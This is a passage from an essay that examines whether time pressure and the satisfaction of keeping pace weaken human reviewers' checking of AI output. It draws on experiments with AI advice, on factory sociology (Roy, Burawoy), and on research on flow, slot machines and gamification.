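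Even so, the AI helped overall. Without the AI, the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 under it, so hurried experts with the AI were still more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it.

A larger experiment did find that people accept bad advice more often when rushed. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Half the participants saw timers, including one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. When the AI's answer came first, people without timers agreed with 41% of the recommendations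 that weren't the best, and people with timers agreed with 59%. When participants had to give their own answer first, the figures were 36% and 44%, a difference the researchers call marginal.

Part of this apparent failure of checking may have been sensible. Unaided participants scored 0.66 out of 1 without timers and 0.51 with them, while the AI averaged 0.70 in both cases, so time pressure widened the AI's lead from 0.04 to 0.19. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking with signal detection theory, finds that accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate. Hurried participants who saw the AI's answer first scored 0.74, not far below the 0.77 of the unhurried ones, although they took 41 seconds per alien instead of 76.

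Doctors can also become much less accurate when rushed. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 50% under a time limit, with no AI advice in either case. A rushed trainee would do well to accept help from a reliable system, but an overseer's job is to find the cases in which the system is wrong. If she relies on it more as she gets busier, average accuracy may stay high even though she is no longer checking the system.

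Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people rejected the AI's best recommendations, so nobody can calculate d′ and c from their published results. The timers may have made participants worse at recognising bad advice, or only more willing to accept any advice.

### What people see first

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hurried people tend to stick with whatever answer comes first. It compares two earlier experiments whose results seem to conflict. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people saw the AI's prediction at the start and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and were more likely to accept it when they had more time.

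If this is right, haste makes reviewers more likely to accept the system's proposal when they see it before forming their own view, as they do in most review of AI output. A reviewer who had to form her own view first would be more likely to stick to it under pressure, including when it was wrong. But the participants in both experiments were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians on 12 simulated cases of badly injured children, all under time limits. The clinicians were more likely to choose the right treatment with AI information and recommendations than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. This is good evidence that AI can help experts in a hurry. But the study had no untimed cases for comparison, so it doesn't show whether time pressure made the clinicians worse at rejecting the wrong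 recommendations.

More time isn't always enough to make people check. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes thought for longer, yet tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. This was a trend rather than a firm result, but it means time per item is a poor measure of scrutiny. Wrong advice can also greatly reduce accuracy without any change of pace. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

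### From a session to a year

Participants in the alien experiment worked for 20 minutes, and the IBM inspectors for four half-days. An overseer may do the same work for years, long enough to form habits, learn where the system fails or stop expecting it to fail.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people did four five-minute blocks, with timers in alternate blocks. The timers did not significantly increase agreement with bad advice when the AI's answer came first. The likely reason, the researchers noticed, was that people who had worked under a timer kept working much as if it were still there. If the same habit forms in offices, a company that halves a reviewer's queue may find that she checks no better, even if she never enjoyed the speed. Researchers who want to detect a lost inclination to check would have to rule out this simpler explanation, perhaps by waiting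 for the habit to fade.

Bad items were also far more common in these experiments than in much AI output. They made up 18% of the IBM chips, about half of Schlegel and Beneke's displays and 40% of the advice about aliens. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), which followed working inspectors for more than twelve weeks, found that they caught a smaller share of the faults when fewer items were faulty. The inspectors seemed to aim for a constant percentage of faulty items among those they passed. Suppose they tolerate about two faults per hundred items. If ten in a hundred arrive faulty, they have to catch eight, or 80%. If four arrive faulty, they have to catch only two, or 50%. If one in a thousand arrives faulty, they could stop looking and still meet their standard. So a highly reliable AI system might weaken checking by itself, and a fast pace could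 add to the problem.

In the same study, the share of faults that inspectors missed fell by half when they began to hear sooner how well they had done. The improvement was in their ability to detect faults. Embrey (1976) treated sensitivity and criterion as separate targets for training inspectors, and found that certain combinations of training methods improved them significantly more than others. An overseer's performance in her first week therefore needn't be permanent. But she can learn from feedback only if somebody finds the errors she missed. When defects are silent, that may take months or never happen.

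Pressure at work also differs from a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists feel hurried by the number of cases waiting, and might respond differently to a caseload than to a ten-second limit. Schoonard and colleagues had the impression from informal factory visits that pressure to meet quotas could grow strong enough to affect inspectors' decisions as well as their speed. That would be a change in their decision criterion, and it may take longer to develop than an experiment lasts.

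In these timed experiments, the pathologists and the alien doctors also couldn't choose to take on more work for the satisfaction of getting through it, which is the choice that matters most to the satisfaction hypothesis. Nor did the researchers measure whether participants enjoyed beating the clock. Swaroop and colleagues describe their puzzles as game-like and motivating in themselves. Hurried participants still accepted more bad advice, but without a dull version of the same task, we can't know whether the fun contributed.

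## Why keeping up can feel rewarding

Some factory workers enjoyed a fast pace in jobs that gave them little else to enjoy. The sociologist Wilhelm Baldamus tried to explain this feeling in *Efficiency and Effort* (1961), drawing on his own time as a factory worker and on later studies of industrial workers.

### Being pulled along by the work

Baldamus thought that work imposes certain discomforts, each with its own form of temporary relief. Karlsson (2010), in *The sociology of Wilhelm Baldamus*, a Swedish review of a book about him, reproduces the scheme:

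| Condition of the work | Discomfort | Temporary relief |
|---|---|---|
| Physical strain, including too intense a pace | Impairment, a feeling of being worn down | Inurement, or getting used to it |
| Repetitiveness | Tedium | Traction |
| Routine, the element of compulsion in all work | Weariness | Contentment, of a dull and heavy sort |

Traction is the pleasant feeling of being pulled along by the rhythm of a task. Someone who stuffs envelopes may find the first 20 a bore, but by the hundredth her hands seem to move by themselves, and stopping would take more effort than going on. Baldamus distinguished several kinds of traction by what does the pulling:

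- **object traction:** the wish to finish a thing that is visibly taking shape
- **batch traction:** the wish to finish a set number of items
- **line traction:** the steady arrival of items on a conveyor
- **machine traction:** a machine that keeps running and needs tending
- **process traction:** a physical or chemical process with its own timing, such as casting molten metal

AI-paced work can exert most of these pulls. A claims assessor's weekly quota is a batch, and a content moderator's queue is something like a line. The developer with her 240 permission prompts has a feature taking shape and, if she runs several agents, machinery to tend. Which pull she feels most may matter a good deal, because wanting a finished feature gives her a reason to care whether it works, whereas she can empty a queue without caring.

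Baldamus called traction a "relative" satisfaction because it is relief from tedium that the work itself causes. Traction should therefore matter most in the dullest jobs. That could explain why the IBM chip inspectors disliked the slower speeds, which may have taken away the rhythm that made the inspection bearable. Slowing a reviewer's queue might likewise help her check better but make her like her job less.

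The scheme also distinguishes traction from speed, though "keeping up" can involve both. Traction relieves monotony, but the scheme groups excessive pace with physical strain, which workers can only expect to get used to. Baldamus therefore gives no reason to think that people enjoy speed itself, and a queue could be rhythmic without being fast.

His categories are ideal types, simplified from experience and observation, and he mostly had piecework in mind. They may also leave out part of the pleasure. Traction tends to make work feel easier, but *The Effort Paradox* (2018), a review of research in psychology and neuroscience, argues that effort can be a source of value as well as a burden, so the same outcome may be more rewarding when a person has worked harder for it. A reviewer who clears a difficult queue by lunchtime may be enjoying the exertion as well as the relief from boredom. *On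 the specifics of valuing effort* (Wolff, 2024) also describes stable differences in how much people value effort. *Boredom and Repetitive Work* (Shackleton, 1981) similarly treats boredom as a person's reaction to a task they perceive as repetitive, and not everyone reacts that way.

### A race against the clock on the wall

Donald Roy, an American sociologist, worked as a drill operator in a machine shop in the mid-1940s and found a livelier pleasure there than traction. The company guaranteed him 85 cents an hour and paid him more if he produced enough. He and his workmates aimed to "make out" at about $1.25 an hour.

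In *Work Satisfaction and Social Reward in Quota Achievement* (1953), Roy argued that money explained only part of piecework operators' effort. Making out, or meeting the quota, took skill and stamina, and bad luck could always spoil it, which made it an exciting game against the clock. When operators compared their days, they were comparing scores more than income. Roy also found that time went faster on piecework and that he felt less tired than when paid by the hour, although he was working harder.

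The game was exciting only when the result was in doubt, on jobs where a man's own effort seemed to decide whether he won. On jobs with generous rates, which the operators called "gravy", a skilled man was sure to meet the quota, and the excitement wore off. On a "stinker", where the quota was out of reach, he gave up, slowed down and took the guaranteed 85 cents.

The psychologist John Atkinson proposed a formula with the same shape in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior* (1957). Let p be a person's own estimate of her chance of success. Atkinson assumed that success is worth more to her the less likely it is, so he set its value at 1 − p. The pull of the task is then proportional to

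p(1 − p).

In Atkinson's model, the appeal of a task to people who mainly want to succeed is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is greatest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at a 90% chance of success, to about 0.01 at 99%, and to zero when success is certain or impossible. Atkinson added that people who mainly fear failure find the uncertain tasks the most unpleasant, so a target that excites one worker can worry another.

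If the game works for a reviewer as it did for Roy, the formula implies that her queue will absorb her most when the load is close to her capacity, because only then is it in real doubt whether she will keep up. She is sure to keep up if the queue takes up half her time, and sure to fall behind if it takes 120%. But a load close to capacity also leaves her very little time to question anything. At 90% utilisation, a three-minute check already takes half an hour to make up. This is a prediction from two pieces of older research, neither of which concerned reviewers.

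In his introduction to Roy's collected papers, *Un sociologue à l'usine*, Jean-Michel Chapoulie observes that the findings come from a single machine shop over slightly less than eleven months, yet nobody has seriously contested them. He also complains that almost everyone who cites them ignores the peculiar historical setting, except Michael Burawoy, who did fieldwork in the same factory thirty years later and built a theory of consent on it. Roy was also in an unusual position, as a doctoral student who liked the company of manual workers and could expect to leave, which probably made it easier to treat the day as a game.

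### Relief from interruptions

Roy's next well-known study, *Banana Time* (1959), describes a job with much less to win. For two months, Roy worked in a small group of machine operatives who repeated very simple operations through extra-long days, six days a week. At first he made up a game, promising himself, for instance, a change of colour after stamping a certain number of pieces, or a pause to clean the block. He had to supply this batch traction himself, and it made the hours feel only a little shorter.

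The other men's daily routine of interruptions helped more. Every morning one of them stole a banana from another's lunchbox, called out "Banana time!" and ate it, while the owner protested. The men also had a peach time, a fish time and a Coke time, each with its own jokes. Then one joke went too far, and the men stopped talking. The machines and the task had not changed, but the days dragged again and Roy's tiredness came back.

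The quarrel removed the company and left the work unchanged, but we can't tell from it how much the banana had contributed, because a quarrel is miserable in itself. It does suggest that things other than rhythm can relieve tedium.

Schneider (2025), in *Meaningful Work in Historical Perspective*, uses self-determination theory, which helps to distinguish the two shops. The theory holds that people need to feel autonomy (a say in what they do), competence (skill at doing it) and relatedness (connection with others). Making out gave the drill operators a feeling of competence and some autonomy in how they went about it. The stolen banana supplied relatedness. A person who reviews AI output alone at a screen may feel competent when the queue is empty but lack connection with coworkers.

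The difference could affect how a reviewer reacts to a doubtful item. Roy's workmates got their relief from stopping, so one more reason to stop would hardly have bothered them. A reviewer whose relief comes from the rhythm of the work loses some of it whenever she investigates.

### What flow requires

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave the best-known account of absorbed work, a state he called flow and began to describe in the 1970s. Flow depends on clear goals, clear feedback and a challenge matched to one's skill. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, quotes his 1990 description, which includes "a sense that one's skills are adequate to cope with the challenges". Csikszentmihalyi later specified that the best kind of flow needs both challenge and skill to be high. An easy task done by an unskilled person is also well matched, but it produces little flow.

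Whether AI-paced review meets these conditions depends on which part of the job one considers:

| Condition of flow | Clearing the queue | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | An empty queue, or the day's quota | No errors left, which nobody can confirm |
| Clear feedback | The count falls after every decision | For silent defects, late or never |
| Challenge matched to skill | Adjustable, since she can look at each item more or less closely | Fixed by the item, which may be trivial or beyond her |

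Clearing the queue meets the conditions fairly well, but catching errors meets them badly, so a reviewer who becomes absorbed is more likely to be absorbed in clearing the queue. The last row matters most because, unlike a chess player, who can't make a strong opponent weaker halfway through the game, a reviewer who is falling behind can skim to make the work match their skill again.

Flow doesn't always undermine oversight. A security specialist looking for a flaw in code has a definite problem, can test her guesses within minutes and knows when she has found something, so she could be in flow while doing exactly what an overseer should. The table would look different for any queue in which reviewers soon learned what they had missed.

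### Losses that look like wins

Slot machines can give feedback that is clear but wrong. On an old machine, a player either wins or loses, but a modern one may let her bet on 20 lines at once, at a cent each. If three of the lines pay five cents each, she has lost five cents overall, but the machine responds with the lights and sounds of a win. Gambling researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

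Over a session, such losses can outnumber the real wins. Suppose a player bets 20 cents on each of 100 spins, or $20 in total. Sixty spins return nothing, 25 return 15 cents each, and 15 return 95 cents each. She gets back $3.75 from the small payouts and $14.25 from the wins, a total of $18, so she loses $2. The machine has signaled a win 40 times, but she lost money on 25 of those spins.

Mike Dixon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested how people react to these outcomes in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010). Forty novices played a slot machine while the researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates arousal. Skin conductance rose about as much after a disguised loss as after a real win, and more after either than after an ordinary loss. Heart rate didn't differ significantly between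 the three outcomes. On one of the two measures, then, the players reacted more to the celebration than to the money. However, arousal isn't the same as pleasure, and the players were all beginners.

The same group used "dark flow" to describe the absorption that slot machines can produce. In *Dark Flow, Depression, and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2018), Dixon and colleagues found that people reported more flow when playing many lines than when playing one, and that those with more symptoms of depression tended to report more of it. The game may give them a rest from feeling low. If so, dark flow resembles traction, a satisfaction that consists largely of relief. But this correlation can't show whether depressed people seek out the state or heavy gambling makes people depressed.

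Thomas argues that gambling differs from ordinary flow in that the player gets misleading feedback on how she is doing, has no real challenge for her skill, and overestimates her control. Csikszentmihalyi had noticed that roulette players develop elaborate systems to predict the wheel. In a 2014 interview he described "junk flow", an experience that may begin as flow and become an addiction to something superficial. Thomas applies this idea to AI-assisted coding.

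A review queue can make mistakes look like progress, even if no one designed it to. When the hurried reviewer of customer replies approves a bad one, the count on her screen falls by one, just as it does for a good one. When she catches an error, she may have to explain it, send the reply back and make up the lost time, so catching it can feel like a setback.

The comparison with slot machines has limits. Reviewers can catch more by looking harder, but players can do nothing to improve their odds. Slot machines also pay out at random, which helps keep people playing, whereas a queue count falls by one with each item cleared. The queue therefore resembles a slot machine more in its misleading feedback than in how hard it is to stop.

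### The machine zone

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll found that for some heavy gamblers, even the feeling of winning had become secondary. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), based on long fieldwork in Las Vegas with gamblers and machine designers, she describes what players called the "machine zone", a state in which they stopped noticing time, worries and other people. One woman told Schüll that she played in order to keep playing, and some players resented a big win because it interrupted them. The fastest video poker players finished a hand every three or four seconds, or about a thousand an hour.

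Roy wanted to make out, and once he had done so he could take it easy. The gamblers in the zone wanted to keep playing without end, so speed and continuity mattered to them in a way they didn't in the machine shop. An engineer who starts another agent whenever one finishes could have either motive. If she is like Roy, she will stop when the feature works and may have time to inspect it. If she is closer to the gamblers, finishing is an unwelcome interruption, and she will start another task to keep going.

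Schüll based her account on interviews with people whose gambling had become a serious problem, so it describes an extreme. It is useful mainly because it shows that people can value an activity's pace separately from its results. This kind of satisfaction would be the most worrying in an overseer, because even a correct objection would feel like an intrusion.

### When pace pleases and when it oppresses

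Most assembly-line workers who spoke to researchers did not find keeping pace absorbing. Charles Walker and Robert Guest interviewed 180 workers from an American car plant for *The Man on the Assembly Line* (1952). Many liked the pay, but they most disliked the job's mechanical pace and repetition. One resented the loss of slack, complaining that the line keeps moving, so a man who has a little trouble with a job can't take the time to do it right.

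A minority saw it differently. One worker got some satisfaction from keeping up with a "rapid-fire" job and was sometimes bored on days when the cars came slowly. He and the man who complained disagreed even though they worked under much the same conditions, which fits Salvendy's later finding that industrial workers were evenly divided over machine pacing.

More recent workers have made the same complaint as the majority. In the Open University's *Activity 1.2 The meaning of work*, a meat worker says that boning a quality ham normally takes two minutes and that the line now allows less than one. A car worker hardly has time to finish one vehicle before the next arrives. Neither describes keeping up as a game. The meat worker knows what good work requires and that the pace rules it out, so keeping up is no reason for pride.

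Schneider cites Walker and Guest for complaints about repetitive work, and mentions studies of turnover in which some workers left because of monotony. Repetition and pace usually come together on an assembly line, so it is hard to tell from such complaints which does the harm. Mikalachki noted in 1975 that high turnover and absenteeism were common in the car industry and blamed badly designed jobs. If the workers who hate the pace leave soonest, interviews with those who stay will make the job seem more satisfying than it is. A similar bias could arise among developers, because those who love running several agents may be the ones who volunteer to do it.

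Three differences between Roy's shop and the car plant seem to decide how a pace feels. The first is whether a worker's skill affects the result. A drill operator could find a better way to set up his machine and finish sooner, while an assembler who worked faster gained at most a few moments before the next car. The second is whether the worker has a goal he can reach. Roy had free time once he met his quota, but the conveyor kept going until the shift was over. The third is whether the worker can give up on a job that goes badly. An operator could fall back on his hourly pay, but an assembler had to deal with the trouble while the next car came towards him.

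By these tests, the developer with her coding agents meets the conditions for enjoying her pace. She chooses how many agents to run, she can speed them up with better instructions, the feature will eventually be finished, and the agents wait when she stops. A content moderator, by contrast, has a queue that never empties, software that times her, and little control over either. She may still find some traction in the rhythm, but judging by the evidence from the car plants, she is more likely to resent the pace.

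The satisfaction hypothesis therefore fits the developer much better than the moderator. If the moderator misses errors, lack of time is the more likely cause, and a slower queue should help. The developer can already slow down but may not want to.

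## How games of speed produce consent

Michael Burawoy asked why factory workers worked as hard as they did, whereas sociologists in the mid-twentieth century had mostly asked why they held back effort. In 1974 he took a job as a machine operator in the South Chicago engine division of a corporation he called Allied, and stayed for ten months. The plant turned out to be the one where Donald Roy had operated a drill thirty years earlier, and the operators were still making out. Burawoy's book about them, *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), is the main source for the fourth link in the satisfaction hypothesis, that enjoying the pace of work leads people to stop questioning its terms.

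### The rules of making out

Each operator at Allied ran one machine, such as a lathe or a drill, and every job had a rate, the hourly output that counted as 100%. Operators earned a bonus for producing more, and the company guaranteed them the wage for 100% even if they produced less. An operator with a hard job could therefore take it easy and produce 70% for the same wage, as Burawoy and Lukacs (1985) explain in *Mythologies of Work*, which compares Allied with a Hungarian factory.

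Operators also faced a ceiling of 140% on the output they handed in. The company's engineers left the rate for a job alone as long as operators stayed within that limit, but anyone who went over risked a rate cut that would make the job harder for everybody. Operators chose their own targets within the limit. Some were satisfied with 125%, while others were "in a foul mood unless they achieve 140 percent", Burawoy wrote in a passage quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026).

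An operator who made 130% could be in a foul mood even though he had earned a bonus. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation from behavioural economics. People judge a result against a reference point, and a loss weighs on them about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases them. For an operator who expects 140%, a day at 130% is a loss of ten points, and it hurts about as much as a gain of 20 to 25 points would please him. A reviewer who expects an empty queue by five o'clock might likewise feel three minutes spent on a doubtful item as a loss.

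Operators could protect themselves against bad days by producing more than 140% and banking the excess. Suppose a man made 160% on Monday and Tuesday but handed in 140% each day. If he made only 100% on the same job on Wednesday, he could add the 40 points saved and hand in 140% again.

### Why players stop asking about the rules

Burawoy, like Roy, found that making out absorbed operators only while they cared about the result, had some influence over it and couldn't be sure of it. An operator who failed still got the guaranteed wage, so it was safe to play.

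Burawoy thought that playing a game leads people to accept its rules. An operator starts because the shift is long, his workmates play and the bonus is worth having. Once he is playing, he has to treat the rate as fixed, much as a chess player planning her next move has to take the way bishops move as given. Over the months he learns tricks that work under these rules and builds up a bank of finished pieces. Both could lose their value if the rules changed, so he now has a reason to defend the rules.

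Burawoy located consent in what people do at work, so an operator who spends every day chasing 140% consents even if he believes the company cheats him and complains about management. Researchers therefore can't measure this kind of consent just by asking workers whether they find their terms fair.

The argument covers only the time people spend playing. An operator could question his rate over lunch or take a grievance to his union. Burawoy and Lukacs also attribute cooperation to Allied's grievance system and seniority rules. The grievance system turned disputes into individual cases, and a worker who moved to another firm had to start again at the bottom of the job ladder. These were solid reasons to stay and cooperate, and observation in a single plant can't show how much the game added.

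### Where the conflict went

To make out, an operator needed a trucker to bring his stock, an attendant to hand out tools, and an inspector to check his first piece. These workers earned a daily rate, so hurrying brought them no extra money, and Allied employed too few of them. At the start of a shift, operators queued outside the tool crib and the inspector's office, and the wait reduced their chances of reaching 140%.

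Management had decided how many inspectors and truckers to employ, but operators took out much of their frustration on the inspectors and truckers. Burawoy thought this was typical of the game, which turned conflict between workers and managers into conflict among workers and so left the terms of the work unchallenged.

The inspector was the closest thing Allied had to an overseer. He could reject a piece, and his pay gave him no reason to rush. A developer who supervises a coding agent is both operator and inspector, because she wants the feature finished and must also decide whether the agent's work is good enough. If she comes to see inspection as the operators did, she will see her own checking as an obstacle. Burawoy observed nobody in that position, so this is only an extrapolation from his account.

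### What happened to quality

Burawoy and Lukacs saw piles of defective pieces on the shop floor at Allied, particularly around the inspector's bench, and blamed rush orders rather than operators chasing a bonus. Managers often made operators break off one job and set up the machine for another that was already late, and compulsory overtime increased as deadlines approached.

Their Hungarian factory, which they called Banki, makes the bonus an even less likely cause. Like Allied, it paid operators by the piece, and it had similar machines and about as many employees. The pressure to produce was greater at Banki because it guaranteed no minimum pay, so an operator who produced 50% got 50% of the pay. Yet Banki's operators worked at least as hard as Allied's and produced better work. Banki had enough inspectors and truckers, planned its production in ten-day periods and hardly ever interrupted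 a job.

The two factories differed in many ways, and Burawoy and Lukacs relied on observation and interviews rather than counts of defective parts. Still, they show that people can work fast for money without quality collapsing. The comparison also favours the capacity route over the inclination route, because the factory with the scrap stood out for having too few support staff and too many interruptions, while its operators had less incentive to hurry.

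### Games that hide time

In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), Roy had described a more defiant side of the same game, in which operators limited their output every day and in several ways. He called it quota restriction when they stopped at an informal ceiling on easy jobs, and goldbricking when they gave up on hopeless ones.

Their output therefore fell into two clusters. The management writer Roger Martin summarised the figures in a passage quoted in a blog post by dmangus (2012). Operators earned one cent per point unless they fell back on the guaranteed wage. About 47% of working hours brought in between 115 and 134 points, and 24% brought in between 35 and 54. The men avoided going above 134 because the timing department would then re-time the job and lower its point value. When Roy once made 150, his workmates angrily told him this.

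The ceiling left skilled men a lot of free time. Suppose an operator could make 180 points an hour on an easy job but meant to hand in only 125 for each hour of an eight-hour day. He would need 1,000 points and would reach that total in about five and a half hours, leaving almost two and a half hours for himself. According to Martin, Roy estimated that quota restriction and goldbricking together held the shop to about half of what it could have produced.

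To keep this time, operators had to hide how fast the work could go. In Roy's day, men with stopwatches walked the shop floor looking for generous rates. Burawoy and Lukacs say workers easily deceived these men and the company eventually gave up the practice. By 1974, the engineers sat in a distant office searching through output records, with little idea which rates were generous. Pendleton and colleagues add that operators kept some slack as insurance against future changes in production. Some also booked finished jobs late to give the men on the next shift a head start.

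So a game of speed can leave people with more free time than their managers know about. Roy's workmates had no duty to spend that time checking anyone's work, and nothing suggests that they did. But a reviewer who, like them, agreed with her colleagues on a limit on output and kept quiet about how fast she could work would at least have time to investigate.

She would find it harder than they did, because review software can record when she opens and closes each item, which would reveal her spare hours. A ceiling also depends on colleagues to enforce it, and a developer working alone with five agents has nobody to tell her that 150 is too many. Pendleton and colleagues stress that such norms grow out of contact between workers, and they note that Tom Lupton's study of two British factories, published in 1963, found this sort of manoeuvring in only one of them.

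### Games that managers design

Operators had invented much of the game of making out. Many employers now supply the game themselves, with points, prizes or leaderboards, a practice known as gamification. Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, tested its effects in a field experiment with salespeople at a fast-growing technology company. The study covered 242 employees and used a basketball-themed sales game, according to strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*.

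The game improved the mood of people who consented to it and worsened the mood of those who didn't. In Knowledge at Wharton's *People love games but does gamification work*, Mollick described a slight drop in sales performance among people who hadn't consented and no corresponding gain among those who had.

In their field experiment, Mollick and Rothbard could decide who got the game but not who consented to it, so those who consented may already have been happier in their jobs or more competitive. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, people were more likely to consent when the game seemed legitimate and when they felt they had some say.

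In the field experiment, consent helped determine whether playing was rewarding, which poses a problem for the order of the chain. Burawoy thought that people come to consent by playing, and the satisfaction hypothesis also puts reward before consent. Both orders could be right, since a person who accepts a game may enjoy it and then accept it more readily. But if consent has to come first, a cheerful reviewer may have accepted the pace before she enjoyed it, and taking away the enjoyment wouldn't make her question the pace.

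In *A Numbers Game* (2020), Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson studied an Indian garment factory that had begun to track each worker's output electronically and in real time. Once workers had a running measure of their output, they turned the job into a private game against it, which nobody had planned. Ranganathan and Benson call this auto-gamification. The introduction of the system served as a natural experiment, which showed that productivity rose when the work was simple and fell when it was complex.

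They explain the difference by how well the number described the job. A count of finished pieces reflects most of what a worker has done when the work is simple, so she can take pride in a high score. In complex work, the count leaves out much of her skill, and trying to raise it is discouraging.

Checking AI output properly is complex work, and the number of items cleared is a poor measure of it. The garment study therefore implies that an on-screen counter should demoralise a conscientious reviewer, which conflicts with the satisfaction hypothesis that she enjoys the count. The hypothesis can still hold if she simplifies the job. Unlike a seamstress, who can't make a complicated garment simple by looking at it less closely, a reviewer can reduce her task to clicking "approve" on anything that looks normal, and the counter then measures exactly what she does. Ranganathan and Benson studied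 how much people produced, so their results can't show whether reviewers make this switch.

### Drivers who play against the app

Ride-hail driving is much closer to AI-paced work than machine-shop work is, since an algorithm offers each trip and the driver has only a short time to respond. In *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), Lindsey Cameron found that drivers play two games. In the relational game, they try to give passengers a pleasant ride and earn a good rating. In the efficiency game, they set limits with passengers and try to make the most money for their time.

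Drivers with much the same app thus found different things to be good at. Reviewers with the same fast queue may likewise play different games. One may compete to clear it while another takes pride in catching mistakes, and only the first fits the satisfaction hypothesis.

Cameron's later article, *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), draws on seven years of qualitative research in the same industry. Many of the drivers she studied liked the work and felt that they had choices, although many earlier studies had portrayed management by algorithm as producing bad jobs. The app splits the job into many small decisions, such as whether to take a particular trip. Cameron calls these choices "constant and confined" because they come up all the time and the company has narrowed the options.

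Some drivers generally went along with the app's suggestions, while others manipulated the information they gave it to get better results. Cameron found that both groups consented. Even the drivers who tricked the app felt skilful for doing so and kept working enthusiastically on the company's terms. She warns that a sense of choice can hide what is wrong with a job's basic conditions.

A developer answering 240 permission prompts also makes constant and confined choices. She can accept or refuse each command, but the prompts don't let her decide how many there should be or how much time each one deserves. If she reacts as the drivers did, answering them may make her feel in charge of an arrangement she never examines. This comparison calls for caution because drivers can quit easily, so the study may include too few who hated the work.

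### What critics dispute

One objection to Burawoy's theory is that people keep up because they have to. Operators at Allied in Chicago had a guaranteed wage but faced layoffs, while those at Banki in Hungary had no such guarantee and lost pay whenever they fell short. To an outsider, operators racing to meet their rates would look roughly the same in both plants, so fast work alone is poor evidence of consent.

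Jeffrey Sallaz goes further in *Permanent Pedagogy* (2015), which is based on his own time in a call centre. He argues that the company got effort from new workers without getting their consent. It gave them little training and left them to solve a changing set of problems, and they tried hard partly because learning to cope was itself a kind of game. Something similar could happen with people who are new to coding agents. They may work at a furious pace for months because the changing tools always give them something to figure out, without ever coming to accept the job.

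Burawoy also said little about who was playing. He argued that the attitudes workers brought from outside mattered much less on the shop floor than their position in production. Salzinger (2001) criticises this neglect of gender in *Manufacturing the Ungendered Subject*, a review of the book. If part of the appeal of making out was showing other men what one could do, the game may have less hold over people who don't care about that. The game was also harder for some workers to win. Burawoy and Lukacs themselves reported that rates at Banki tended to be tougher on jobs done by women and Roma workers than on those done by more skilled men.

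In *Beyond Burawoy* (1983), Dan Clawson and Richard Fantasia argued that Burawoy had made too little of resistance, and that conflict and consent exist side by side on the shop floor. Roy's workmates, for example, played hard but also conspired to keep the company from learning how fast they could work. The satisfaction hypothesis requires a fairly strong form of consent, in which people who play stop resisting, but Roy's workmates kept resisting while they played.

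Burawoy's view of consent became less settled as conditions changed. In 1985, he and Lukacs wrote that Allied's institutions had seemed natural and inevitable in 1974, but that recession, unemployment and attacks on unions had since allowed managers to use the same institutions to force concessions from workers. *Manufacturing Consent revisited* (2012), his return to the book, presents factory discipline as the product of both coercion and consent, with the quota game as one important part of it. On this reading, a game can produce consent while workers feel reasonably safe, but when they don't, much of their compliance may come from fear.

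### Accepting the terms and accepting the output

Even if Burawoy was right about all of this, he explained why workers accept the terms of their work. An overseer fails when she accepts a bad output. These are different acts. A worker accepts terms when she works to a given pace, target or measure without contesting it, and she accepts an output when she lets a particular item pass. People can do either without the other:

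| | Lets doubtful items pass | Stops doubtful items |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the terms** | A developer who enjoys her 240 approvals and questions none | A security tester who loves a fast contest and wins by finding flaws |
| **Resents the terms** | A moderator who hates her quota and clicks through to meet it | An auditor who complains about her caseload and still rejects bad files |

Cameron's rebellious drivers are the best evidence that people can accept the terms of their work and still question an algorithm's outputs. They consented to the job, but they distrusted what the algorithm offered and worked around it. However, they had a reason to be critical, because they lost time and money on a bad trip. When a reviewer approves faulty code or a misleading reply to a customer, somebody else usually bears the consequences, often much later.

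To get from accepting the terms to accepting bad outputs, the hypothesis needs some link between them. The most plausible one is the score. Suppose a reviewer normally clears one item a minute, and a doubtful item would take her three extra minutes to investigate. The check costs her three cleared items. Let p be the chance that the item is bad, k the credit she gets for catching an error, and m what catching it is worth to her for its own sake, with k and m both measured in cleared items. The check is worth making if

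p(k + m) > 3.

In many queues k is zero because the counter registers only items cleared. Whether she investigates then depends on m, how much she cares about errors that her score leaves out. If m is 60, she will investigate any item with more than a 5% chance of being bad, but if m falls to 6, she will investigate only those with more than a 50% chance. In signal detection theory terms, her criterion has risen, even if she can tell good items from bad ones as well as before.

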